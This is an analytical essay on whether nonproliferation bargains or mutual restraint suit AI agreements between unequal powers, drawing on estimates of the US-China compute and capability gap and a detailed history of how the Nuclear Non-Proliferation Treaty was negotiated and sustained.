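# Nonproliferation Bargains and Mutual Restraint as Models for AI Agreements Between Unequal Powers

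## Two kinds of agreement, and what a power gap changes

Governments that want to control a dangerous technology have mostly used one of two kinds of agreement. In a nonproliferation bargain, the leading states keep a capability and the others give it up in exchange for something else. Under mutual restraint, every party, including the strongest, accepts limits on its own capability, though the limits need not be equal. Most examples come from arms control, and people who draft agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now borrow from both kinds.

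The parties are seldom equals. The leader is the party ahead in the capability at issue, and a laggard is a party behind it that could still try to catch up. The gap between them affects what each would gain by refusing to sign, and so what each will ask in return for signing. In AI, the size of the gap depends a good deal on whether one measures it in compute (the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models), model quality or time.

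### Four questions

Four questions distinguish the two kinds of agreement from each other and from denial, which means restricting others' access to a technology without getting their consent or offering anything in return.

| | Nonproliferation bargain | Mutual restraint | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it limit? | Only the states that lack the capability | Every party, the leader included | Only the target |
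| Are the limits equal? | No | Sometimes | No |
| What passes between the parties? | An inducement, from leaders to the rest | Each side's limit in exchange for the other's | Nothing |
| Who enforces? | The leaders, often with an inspecting body | The parties themselves, or an inspecting body | Whoever controls the supply |

US controls on the export of AI chips to China are a form of technology denial, not an agreement. But they affect the terms of a possible agreement, because a lagging country that cannot easily get the technology has less reason to hold out for large concessions.

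An inducement is anything one state offers another to get it to accept or keep a limit. It can be money, technology, extra time to comply, or a security guarantee, which is a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one or not to attack it. For AI, the usual offer is benefit sharing, in which states without frontier models (the most capable models of their day) get part of the gains through money, access to models, compute or know-how. A limit on the leader can also be an inducement, in which case the agreement combines both kinds. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is an example. Five states keep nuclear weapons, the rest renounce them in exchange for civilian nuclear technology, and the five also promise to negotiate on disarmament.

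*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) sorts the options for military AI largely by who enforces them. States enforce NPT+, a nonproliferation regime with norms on use. Intrusive limits on development are called technology caps if states enforce them and international verification if an international body does. The paper also includes hegemony and an international monopoly, in which one organisation controls cutting-edge AI. Some agreements are self-enforcing because each party would be worse off if it broke them.

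Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that NPT+ is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies, and that there is no clear example of major powers restricting such a technology when it had no ready substitute. If they are right, mutual restraint on advanced AI would be new. The naval and missile treaties of the twentieth century are the obvious places to look for counterexamples.

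### How the chance of catching up moves preferences

Take one leader and one laggard, and let *q* be the chance that the laggard catches up if both race. There are three outcomes to compare.

- Both race. With probability 1 − *q* the leader stays ahead, which is worth 9 to the leader and 0 to the laggard. With probability *q* the laggard draws level and each gets 3. On average the leader gets 9 − 6*q* and the laggard 3*q*.
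- The leader alone holds the capability and pays the laggard 2. Sole possession without the cost of a race is worth 10, so the leader keeps 8.
- Both accept the same limit, which is worth 5 to each.

The numbers are invented, and other numbers would shift the thresholds, but the low value for an evenly matched race has some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, points to particular dangers when competitors are closely matched.

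| Payoffs (leader, laggard) | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.4, 0.3 | 6, 1.5 | 3.6, 2.7 |
| Leader-only possession, payment of 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| Shared equal limit | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Agreement that both prefer to a race | None | Leader-only possession | Shared limit |

A leader with a safe lead likes racing best. At *q* = 0.1 it would pay the laggard at most 1.6 to stand aside, so it would refuse to pay 2, though a smaller payment would benefit both. At *q* = 0.5 both sides do better with the payment of 2 than with a race. At *q* = 0.9 the laggard refuses the payment, and the leader, which now expects only 3.6 from a race, prefers the equal limit it would have refused at the two lower values. With these payoffs, both preferences switch at *q* = 2/3.

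The leader could offer the laggard more to accept a nonproliferation bargain. At *q* = 0.9, the laggard needs at least 2.7. But it also knows that the leader would now rather share a limit than race, so it can hold out for 5, which leaves the leader no better off than under the shared limit. The compensation a laggard can demand may therefore jump, rather than rise smoothly, as it gets closer to the leader.

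Unequal limits make mutual restraint possible across a much wider gap, provided the laggard accepts formal inferiority. If a limit is worth 7 to the leader and 3 to the laggard, the leader does better under it than in a race once *q* passes one-third, and the laggard never does worse. A laggard that expects to overtake is harder to satisfy. If winning outright were worth 9 to it, it would prefer a race even to an equal limit once *q* passed five-ninths.

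The payoffs depend on the leader continuing to provide the inducement. But a laggard that shuts down its programme lowers its own *q*, which reduces the most it can demand, for example from 1.5 at *q* = 0.5 to 0.3 at *q* = 0.1. It therefore has good reason to want the inducement early, or in a form the leader cannot take back.

They also assume that each side can tell whether the other is keeping to a shared limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt this for advanced AI, where they think the obstacles to verification may have no technical solution. They observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has carried out its intrusive inspections mainly in regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted similar scrutiny. Cyber weapons are also hard to inspect because they lose most of their value once someone else knows what is in the arsenal.

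The chance of catching up is what matters, and it can be high even when the present gap is wide. In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, yet the Baruch Plan, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, still failed. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement US dominance. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping anyone else from getting the bomb. On that reading, the treaty required near-parity between the superpowers as well as a wide gap between them and other states, which is a reason not to treat the power gap in AI as a single gap.

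### Three gaps in AI

The United States leads China, those two lead every other state, and states have a more doubtful lead over private groups.

The United States has far more AI compute than China. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan on the same research. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but 10% by performance, because so many of its chips are less powerful.

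Individual sites differ even more. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used the company's chip sales to work out which chips fill the buildings. They estimated that the campus has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% (3% to 12% across the interval) of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Only two other Chinese sites seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

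China is held back by a shortage of chips, not electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. In chips the gap is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will make roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei this year, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. High-bandwidth memory is a main constraint. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

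The US lead over China in model quality is a matter of months. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months. In October, Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

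These figures are less certain than they look. Laboratories release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier US one exactly, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) shows that measuring to the nearest US model above or below it will over- or understate the lag. Fitting a trend line to each country's models is probably better. The measured gap also depends on the test. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. Three months earlier, British and US government testers had found a much bigger difference in cyber capabilities. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Negotiators who care about dangerous capabilities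 should give the cyber result more weight than the 3%.

So *q* looks small when measured in chips but large when measured in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the chips are the real advantage, and that they let the United States restrain itself with little sacrifice. By Parrack's figures, the United States has nine times China's compute, and a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, so the US laboratory might do research only 1.9 times as fast. The United States could then hold its research to China's pace with a fraction of its chips. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left over to run AI in its economy and armed forces.

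In the table's terms, a limit on research alone is worth more than 5 to a leader with that much compute in reserve. This suggests that a wide gap need not make a leader unwilling to limit itself. The argument depends on the laggard being unable to take the lead by other means, and Parrack concedes that it would not hold if China could steal model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or copy US methods. A laggard might also see little benefit in a limit that leaves the leader's 17-to-1 advantage in place.

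The gap between those two countries and everyone else is wider in most respects. If the United States and China have received 82% of AI compute since 2022, all other countries together have received about 18%. Training compute is even more concentrated. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Data-centre power is more evenly spread, with about 31 gigawatts outside both countries, according to figures from Everlyn and colleagues.

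For a state with no frontier laboratory, a lag in months mostly describes the models it can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights are published for anyone to run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap on its capabilities index averaged 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many states could therefore use a fairly recent model if they had the chips to run it, but they have almost no prospect of training a rival model. Their *q* as developers is close to zero, and they have little to bargain with except their markets, their votes and whatever part of the chip supply chain they control.

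Private groups are the hardest to place, because the companies that build AI are private groups themselves. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that promises restraint is therefore promising it largely on behalf of firms, and must be able to make them comply. Criminals, terrorists and hobbyists cannot train a frontier model, but they can copy one, whereas only specialists ever had comparable access to nuclear weapons materials. The United States and China could well agree to keep dangerous models from such groups without agreeing on anything about their own models.

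Two questions need historical evidence because invented payoffs cannot answer them. The first is whether a wide power gap leads states to a nonproliferation bargain and a narrow one to mutual restraint, or whether other factors determine which agreement they reach. The second is what the weaker side had to receive before it would sign the agreement and then stay in it.

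## How the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was bargained, 1965 to 1970

Negotiators produced the NPT in two stages. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed, largely in private, on a ban on transferring or acquiring nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear states and the superpowers' allies then spent 1967 and the first half of 1968 asking for something in return. By then the ban was hardly open to change, so they bargained mostly over what to add to it.

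### The superpowers settle the prohibition

US officials expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. In February 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that eight more states would have them within ten years, according to Alberque's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017). China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The treaty's timing is odd if its purpose was to lock in the leaders' advantage. Nicholas Miller, a reviewer in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), *Forum on "The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime"*, points out that the superpowers' lead in nuclear technology was greatest in the 1950s, when they were still spreading it to their clients. They made the compromises the treaty needed only after the Chinese test, when their lead had been shrinking for more than a decade. That fits the earlier payoff table, in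 which a leader with a safe lead will concede little for a deal. Miller's own explanation is that the great powers were learning from experience and acted when something shocked them.

The United States put forward a draft treaty on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union replied with its own on 24 September (Shaker 2016). They disagreed mainly over sharing nuclear weapons within an alliance. Since 1960 the United States had been proposing a Multilateral Force, a nuclear force that NATO members would own jointly. Alberque describes this as partly a nonproliferation measure, since it would give West Germany a voice in nuclear decisions and so less reason to build its own bomb. Soviet leaders saw it as a way for West Germany to get one. According to the Wilson Center, an earlier understanding between the superpowers had failed on this point because East Germany and Poland objected, and Poland's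 leader, Władysław Gomułka, accused Khrushchev of caring more about a Chinese bomb than a West German one.

The deadlock broke in the summer of 1966, in talks that both governments could disown. Roland Timerbaev, a former Soviet diplomat, reconstructs them from US and Soviet records in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999). Adrian Fisher, deputy head of the US arms control agency, had instructions to try out a text on the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Alexei Roshchin, as a purely personal exchange of views. The text banned transfers to any non-nuclear state but did not mention transfers to groups of states. If Roshchin asked about the omission, Fisher was to say only that he was looking for simple wording. Roshchin noticed the omission and called the text a step in the Soviet direction but not a basis for negotiation.

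Fisher then suggested to Washington that the treaty also ban indirect transfers through a third state, a group of states or a military alliance. To make this easier for West Germany to accept, he proposed that the treaty last only five or ten years. Nothing came of the time limit at that stage, but the allies soon raised the same point. On 30 August his superior, William Foster, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that no treaty was possible without a ban on transfers to groups.

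In September George Bunn, the US agency's chief lawyer, told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would not accept a treaty that changed NATO's existing nuclear arrangements or barred allies from consulting about nuclear defence. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, came to New York with instructions that such consultation need not prevent an agreement, because the treaty would not mention it.

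Negotiators then met for a week at the Waldorf Astoria Hotel, where, according to Alberque, they reached the compromise on which the treaty rests. The United States gave up a jointly owned force but could keep nuclear weapons on allied territory under US control. In exchange for giving up its hope of using the treaty to weaken NATO, the Soviet Union gained assurance that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) likewise attributes Soviet acceptance of the US weapons to the determination to rule out a German arsenal.

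West Germany had the most at stake in this exchange but did not take part in it. National Security Adviser Walt Rostow had advised President Johnson to reach agreement with the Soviet Union first and persuade the European allies afterwards. In April 1967 the United States told those allies in writing that it interpreted the treaty as dealing only with what it prohibited. Under this interpretation, stationing US weapons in Europe involved no transfer, and a future federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members.

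### What the other states added

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. They had not yet agreed on safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, so they left that article blank. The draft recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but it mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and had no end date.

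In November 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Non-nuclear states could hold the August draft to that standard, and the draft was plainly lopsided. India objected that it did nothing about existing weapons. Brazil wanted to keep the option of using nuclear explosions for engineering work such as digging canals. Italy and West Germany disliked a permanent commitment, and the members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, did not want outside inspectors to replace their own.

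These states could not stop the superpowers from agreeing, but the superpowers needed them to vote for the treaty and then join it. Jonathan Hunt's history *The Nuclear Club* describes how Alfonso García Robles of Mexico used that need in 1968. Latin American and African delegations had held a numerical advantage in the General Assembly since 1965. García Robles told the Assembly that the draft should look more like the Treaty of Tlatelolco if it was to win a commanding majority. That treaty, concluded the year before, created a Latin American nuclear-free zone and had no separate class of nuclear states. According to Hunt's doctoral thesis, *Into the bargain*, states without nuclear weapons could write some of their preferences into the text because earlier efforts had failed, the treaty needed broad consent, and Latin American states were holding parallel talks.

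The superpowers revised their draft treaty in three rounds. In September 1967 Mexico had proposed a duty to help other states with civilian technology, an article on peaceful explosions and another on disarmament. The revised draft of January 1968 included a version of each, along with an agreed article on safeguards and a 25-year term. In March the superpowers accepted Swedish amendments that strengthened the disarmament article and provided for regular review conferences. In May, during the debate in New York, they widened the technology article to cover equipment and materials, with special consideration for developing areas.

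The Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. On 1 July the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and more than 50 other states signed it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

| Article | Who is bound | To what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone; not to help non-nuclear states make or acquire them | On entry into force |
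| II | Non-nuclear states | Not to receive, make or acquire nuclear explosives, or seek help in making them | On entry into force |
| III | Non-nuclear states; exporters | Non-nuclear states accept safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material; all parties export to such states only under safeguards | Talks on safeguards begin within 180 days of entry into force, and the agreement takes effect within 18 months of their start |
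| IV | All parties, especially those able to help | To respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology | No date |
| V | All parties, in practice the nuclear-weapon states | To make any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available cheaply to non-nuclear parties | Talks to begin "as soon as possible" |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The arms race to end "at an early date"; no date for disarmament |
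| X | All parties | To give three months' notice, with reasons, before withdrawing; to decide jointly how long the treaty will continue | A conference after 25 years |

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China met this definition, and the cutoff date meant that no other state could qualify later. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992.

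The deadlines in the table reflect the nuclear states' stronger bargaining position. Non-nuclear states had to open talks with inspectors within a fixed number of days, while the nuclear states had no deadline for any of their obligations. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, observes in Asterisk magazine that the disarmament mandate came with no timeline. The mandate is also a duty to negotiate, which a state can keep performing for decades without destroying a warhead, and it applies to every party, so no particular state has to go first.

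The treaty's prohibitions leave gaps. *Fighting Proliferation* notes that Article I leaves "assistance" unclear, and Article II forbids a state to build a bomb but not to make the material for one. A country could therefore enrich uranium or separate plutonium under inspection and lawfully come close to having a weapon. Jane Vaynman, another of the reviewers in Gavin and colleagues, traces this partly to the bargaining. Britain had warned that gas centrifuges might let weak states enrich uranium in secret, and had considered whether the treaty needed revising. US officials thought the danger smaller, and because non-nuclear states were already asking for concessions, they judged further restrictions not worth pursuing.

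### What different states obtained

The main gains for developing countries were the technology clauses. Article IV recognised their right to civilian nuclear energy and made a general promise of help, without fixing an amount or naming a supplier. Article V appeared more specific, promising peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research and development. But these explosions never proved practical for engineering, and no state ever obtained one under the article.

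Industrial states without nuclear weapons worried more about their nuclear industries than about aid. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would expose commercial secrets and burden their firms while US and British competitors avoided inspection. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to place their own civilian plants under international safeguards. This was a small, voluntary limit on two of the nuclear powers, and it excluded military sites. Article III also let states conclude safeguards agreements as a group, which allowed Euratom to keep a role.

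Allies also had protection from outside the treaty. NATO members and several Asian states relied on US security guarantees, and the Warsaw Pact countries relied on Soviet ones. West Germany lost its chance to co-own a nuclear force but gained a seat on the NATO body that plans for nuclear war. Most of the guarantees were older than the treaty's first draft, so not all of this was offered in exchange for signing. But a state that built its own bomb would have put its guarantee at risk.

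For a state such as Sweden, the most valuable part of the bargain was that other states would also forgo nuclear weapons. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) reports that in 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly and easily but had no wish to, and that its decision would depend on what West Germany did. West Germany's signature met that concern, which no supply of uranium could have done.

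States outside the alliances asked for a guarantee of their own and received a weak one. *Into the bargain* recounts that the Vietnam War had made the United States wary of new commitments. On 19 June 1968 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 255 by ten votes to none. The resolution recognised that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state, or the threat of one, would require the Council to act at once. It also welcomed the stated intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to assist any victim that had joined the treaty. All three had a veto, so the assurance was weakest against the states that gave it. Many non-nuclear states had also sought a promise that nuclear weapons would not be used against them, but the resolution did not include one. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962, abstained and never signed the treaty.

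The 25-year term mattered most to states that could have built a bomb, because it meant that they had not renounced one permanently and that the nuclear states would have to seek their agreement again in 1995. The withdrawal clause also let a state leave before then, on three months' notice, if it decided that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject had endangered its "supreme interests".

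### Collusion, price discrimination or an empty promise

Scholars disagree about what held this package together. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) starts from the secret talks of 1966 and combines two older theories. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain that most states entered willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. In the other, it is a cartel that the superpowers imposed. The paper argues that neither theory explains the treaty alone. A few states would want the bomb whatever everyone else did, so the superpowers had to coerce them, which was feasible only because there were so few. Neither superpower wanted to restrain its clients while the other armed its own, so they had to act together.

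The negotiating record supports much of this. Fisher's deniable talks with Roshchin look like collusion, as does Rostow's advice to settle with the Soviet Union before telling the allies. There was also a willing majority, with more than 50 states signing on the first day.

However, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many states the treaty restrained. McNamara's list of likely nuclear powers, which Robichaud reproduces, named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. When the treaty entered into force in 1970, Sweden was the only one of the eight that had ratified it. West Germany, Japan and Australia had signed but took three to six more years to ratify. The other four had not signed. Most of the early joiners were states that nobody expected to build a bomb, so the treaty was easy to enforce on them, but that is little evidence of how hard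 it would be to restrain the rest.

Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why the superpowers changed course is weaker. They attribute the change to trouble with newly nuclear allies, with France defying the United States inside NATO and China breaking with the Soviet Union. Leopoldo Nuti disputes this in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. He argues that the Soviet Union's main concern was always Germany, and that the United States changed course once Soviet missiles could reach its own territory and sharing weapons with allies became too dangerous. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat at the UN had said the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension.

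Nuti's argument is stronger, at least on the Soviet side. Soviet negotiators spent 1966 closing off a West German route to the bomb, and East German and Polish leaders had pressed the same point earlier. This also suggests that collusion worked mainly on allies, because each superpower could put pressure on its own, while a non-aligned state could play one off against the other. India and Brazil both stayed out of the treaty, and *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of its later extension, finds that the division of the world into two blocs had given hold-outs opportunities to evade superpower pressure.

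Verdier focuses more on how the leaders set the terms for joining than on why they acted. His model treats the nuclear states as a single seller facing pairs of local rivals. A state that has the bomb when its rival doesn't gets *z* − *c*, where *z* is the intensity of the rivalry and *c* is the cost of building the weapon. Its unarmed rival gets −*z*. If neither has the bomb, each gets 0, and if both do, each gets −*c*. Joining the treaty therefore leaves a state worse off by *z* − *c* whether or not its rival joins. If the leaders threaten a sanction *d* against any state that stays out, they must offer it at least *z* − *c* − *d* to join.

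Joining is no use if the state then cheats. Let *u* be the chance that cheating goes undetected. When the leaders pay only the minimum, the penalty for detected cheating must be at least (*z* − *c*)*u*/(1 − *u*) + *d*. If *z* = 6, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, the payment is 3, and the penalty must be at least 5 if inspectors miss half of all cheating and at least 17 if they miss four-fifths. Verdier also finds that harsher treatment of states outside the treaty requires harsher treatment of cheats inside it, because it drives in members that are less willing to comply.

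When there are many pairs of rivals, the leaders have to decide how many of them one treaty should cover. A treaty offers everyone the same terms, so offering more to attract one more pair means offering more to every pair that would have joined for less. Past a certain point, the leaders give up less by making a separate deal, even though each one has to be negotiated from scratch. Past a second point, they would have to give up more for a state's abstention than it is worth to them, so they exclude the state and punish it instead.

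This gives three groups of states, and Verdier finds examples of each. Sweden, Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco joined on the treaty's own terms. Allies of the superpowers joined with security guarantees, though some later came under more pressure. When South Korea arranged to buy a French plutonium separation plant in the 1970s, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country. In the third group, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa held out for decades. Verdier's statistics on when states ratified are consistent with this grouping. A state in a long-running rivalry was 41% less likely to ratify at any given time, while a superpower's defence guarantee made ratification 71% more likely, except among Latin American members of the Rio Pact.

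Verdier's sorting of states is persuasive, but the model doesn't explain how the text came about. In the model, the leaders make an offer that the others can only accept or reject. Verdier counts Mexico among the states that might have signed for much less, yet Mexico proposed several of the clauses that the superpowers added. Its bargaining power came from votes in the General Assembly, not from any prospect of a Mexican bomb. Verdier also sets the disarmament promise aside and identifies the cheap peaceful explosions of Article V as the treaty's explicit reward. If they had been the real inducement, the treaty should have lost members when Article V delivered nothing.

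In a 2014 article that Gavin and colleagues review, Dane Swango doubts that the technology clauses were an inducement and argues that the United States conceded little by accepting Article IV. It was already supplying civilian nuclear technology to countries it favoured, and it continued to decide whom to help according to its broader interests. The treaty did not make this help conditional on membership, so a state could stay out and still hope to receive it. The offer appealed most to countries with no nuclear industry, which were not the ones US officials feared. Advanced states such as West Germany could already build reactors, and might even lose business if they had to share what they knew.

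Swango's objection is hard to answer when the question is why particular states signed, because a benefit that a state can have without joining gives it no reason to join. The objection also applies to most alliance guarantees, which were in place before the treaty as well, though Swango does not take it that far. Guarantees differ in that a state could lose them. South Korea's reactor shows that a state could lose civilian supplies too, but that case involved US pressure on one ally and was not part of the treaty's terms.

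The reply is that non-nuclear states would not have accepted the treaty without Article IV, regardless of its value to any one of them. Vaynman reads Swango's own evidence partly this way, because it shows non-nuclear states pressing for greater inducements and US officials treating the promise as necessary to make the bargain viable, even though few expected them to keep it. Hunt's account of the Mexican campaign supports the same view. Timerbaev goes further on Article VI, arguing that non-nuclear states would have refused to renounce nuclear weapons without the commitment to negotiate on disarmament.

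We can't know how the 1968 vote would have gone without the clauses. But the superpowers resisted additions, then made them in January, March and May, each time shortly after other states had asked. They would hardly have done so if the text was going to pass anyway. So Swango is probably right that aid did not persuade individual states to sign, but the reply is probably also right that the promise of aid helped secure the treaty.

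Putting an existing policy into a treaty also allowed developing countries that were refused a reactor to complain of a broken promise, whereas before 1968 they could complain only about US policy. They made that complaint when supplier states began to tighten their export rules in the 1970s. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), developing countries have always regarded the suppliers' group as an illegitimate cartel that imposes barriers the NPT never provided for.

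## What has kept states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what strains it

Almost no members have left the NPT, despite complaints about broken promises. About 190 states belong to it, and India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, counts it among the most widely adhered-to security treaties. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises, three that never joined, and North Korea, the only member to announce its withdrawal. No other state has built a bomb after joining as a non-nuclear member. McNamara expected eight new nuclear powers within ten years. In the more than sixty years since, six states have acquired nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, has given them up.

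These totals cannot be used to tell which part of the bargain kept states from building nuclear weapons. A state may have abstained because it valued the aid, relied on an ally, feared punishment or trusted its neighbours to abstain too. It may also never have wanted the weapons. Political scientists have tried to separate these explanations statistically, but they have very few cases of proliferation to study.

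### Civilian aid

Offering civilian nuclear technology in exchange for renouncing the bomb makes sense only if the technology does not help the recipient build one. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether it does, using more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. However, a government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors first, so some agreements may result from an interest in weapons rather than cause it.

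*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) argues that civilian nuclear programmes also hold states back from developing weapons. They draw scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence services, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and they leave a country dependent on imported fuel and equipment that suppliers can cut off.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) looked only at help that bears directly on weapons: bomb designs, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, Kroenig fitted a hazard model to estimate the risk that a state without the bomb would acquire it in a given year. States that had received this help ran a 711% higher risk. Among the 18 states that already had a weapons programme, the increase was 338%. When Kroenig compared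 recipients with otherwise similar states, the increase was more than 1,200%.

These large effects are estimated from few events. Nine states acquired the bomb in that period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. Nine of the 12 recipients still had no bomb in 2000. The result holds if China, Israel or Pakistan is dropped from the data, but with so few cases the definitions matter. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out that Kroenig's definition leaves out Britain's part in the US wartime bomb project, although the United States accepted that it would lead to a British bomb. Kroenig also records help only as present or absent, so seven years of French work in Israel count the same as a much smaller transfer. Kroenig lists Egypt as a recipient but also describes it as a country that failed for lack of a supplier.

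Kroenig's finding is also of limited use for judging Article IV because it excludes research reactors, power stations, fuel services and scientific exchanges, which make up most of what the treaty's members received. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) comes closer to what the article promises by studying technical projects run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It finds that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. As with Fuhrmann's agreements, though, governments choose what to ask for, and those with military plans may ask for different things.

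Gibbons (2020) finds in *Supply to Deny* that the United States used civilian nuclear cooperation to persuade governments to join the treaty, and that its partners in this cooperation joined sooner than other states. This partly answers Swango's objection that Washington conceded nothing new in Article IV, since an existing policy could still help persuade states to join. But these partners were often already friendly with Washington and might have joined early anyway.

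Aid could well have had both effects. A reactor agreement can help persuade a government to sign and accept inspectors, and it can also train the engineers a later government would need to build a bomb. In the earlier payoff model, compensating a laggard with the technology itself raises *q*, its chance of catching up. The safest aid, such as medical isotopes, is therefore far from the fuel cycle, but it is also worth least to a state that could build a bomb.

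Suppliers did not reserve civilian nuclear assistance for members that complied with the treaty. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann examined agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to explain why countries export civilian nuclear technology, and found very little support for explanations based on norms and nonproliferation. Kroenig summarises the result as showing that exporters acted mainly for strategic reasons. A government deciding whether to join could see that it was more likely to get reactors by being useful to a great power than by joining the treaty.

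### Protection and punishment

There is more consistent evidence that security guarantees discourage proliferation. Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combine statistical models with a case study of South Korea and find that protected states were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. In Kroenig's data, a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state is associated with about an 83% lower risk of acquisition, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the estimate is smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Guarantees may therefore be better at preventing programmes than at stopping them, but the sample is too small to be sure.

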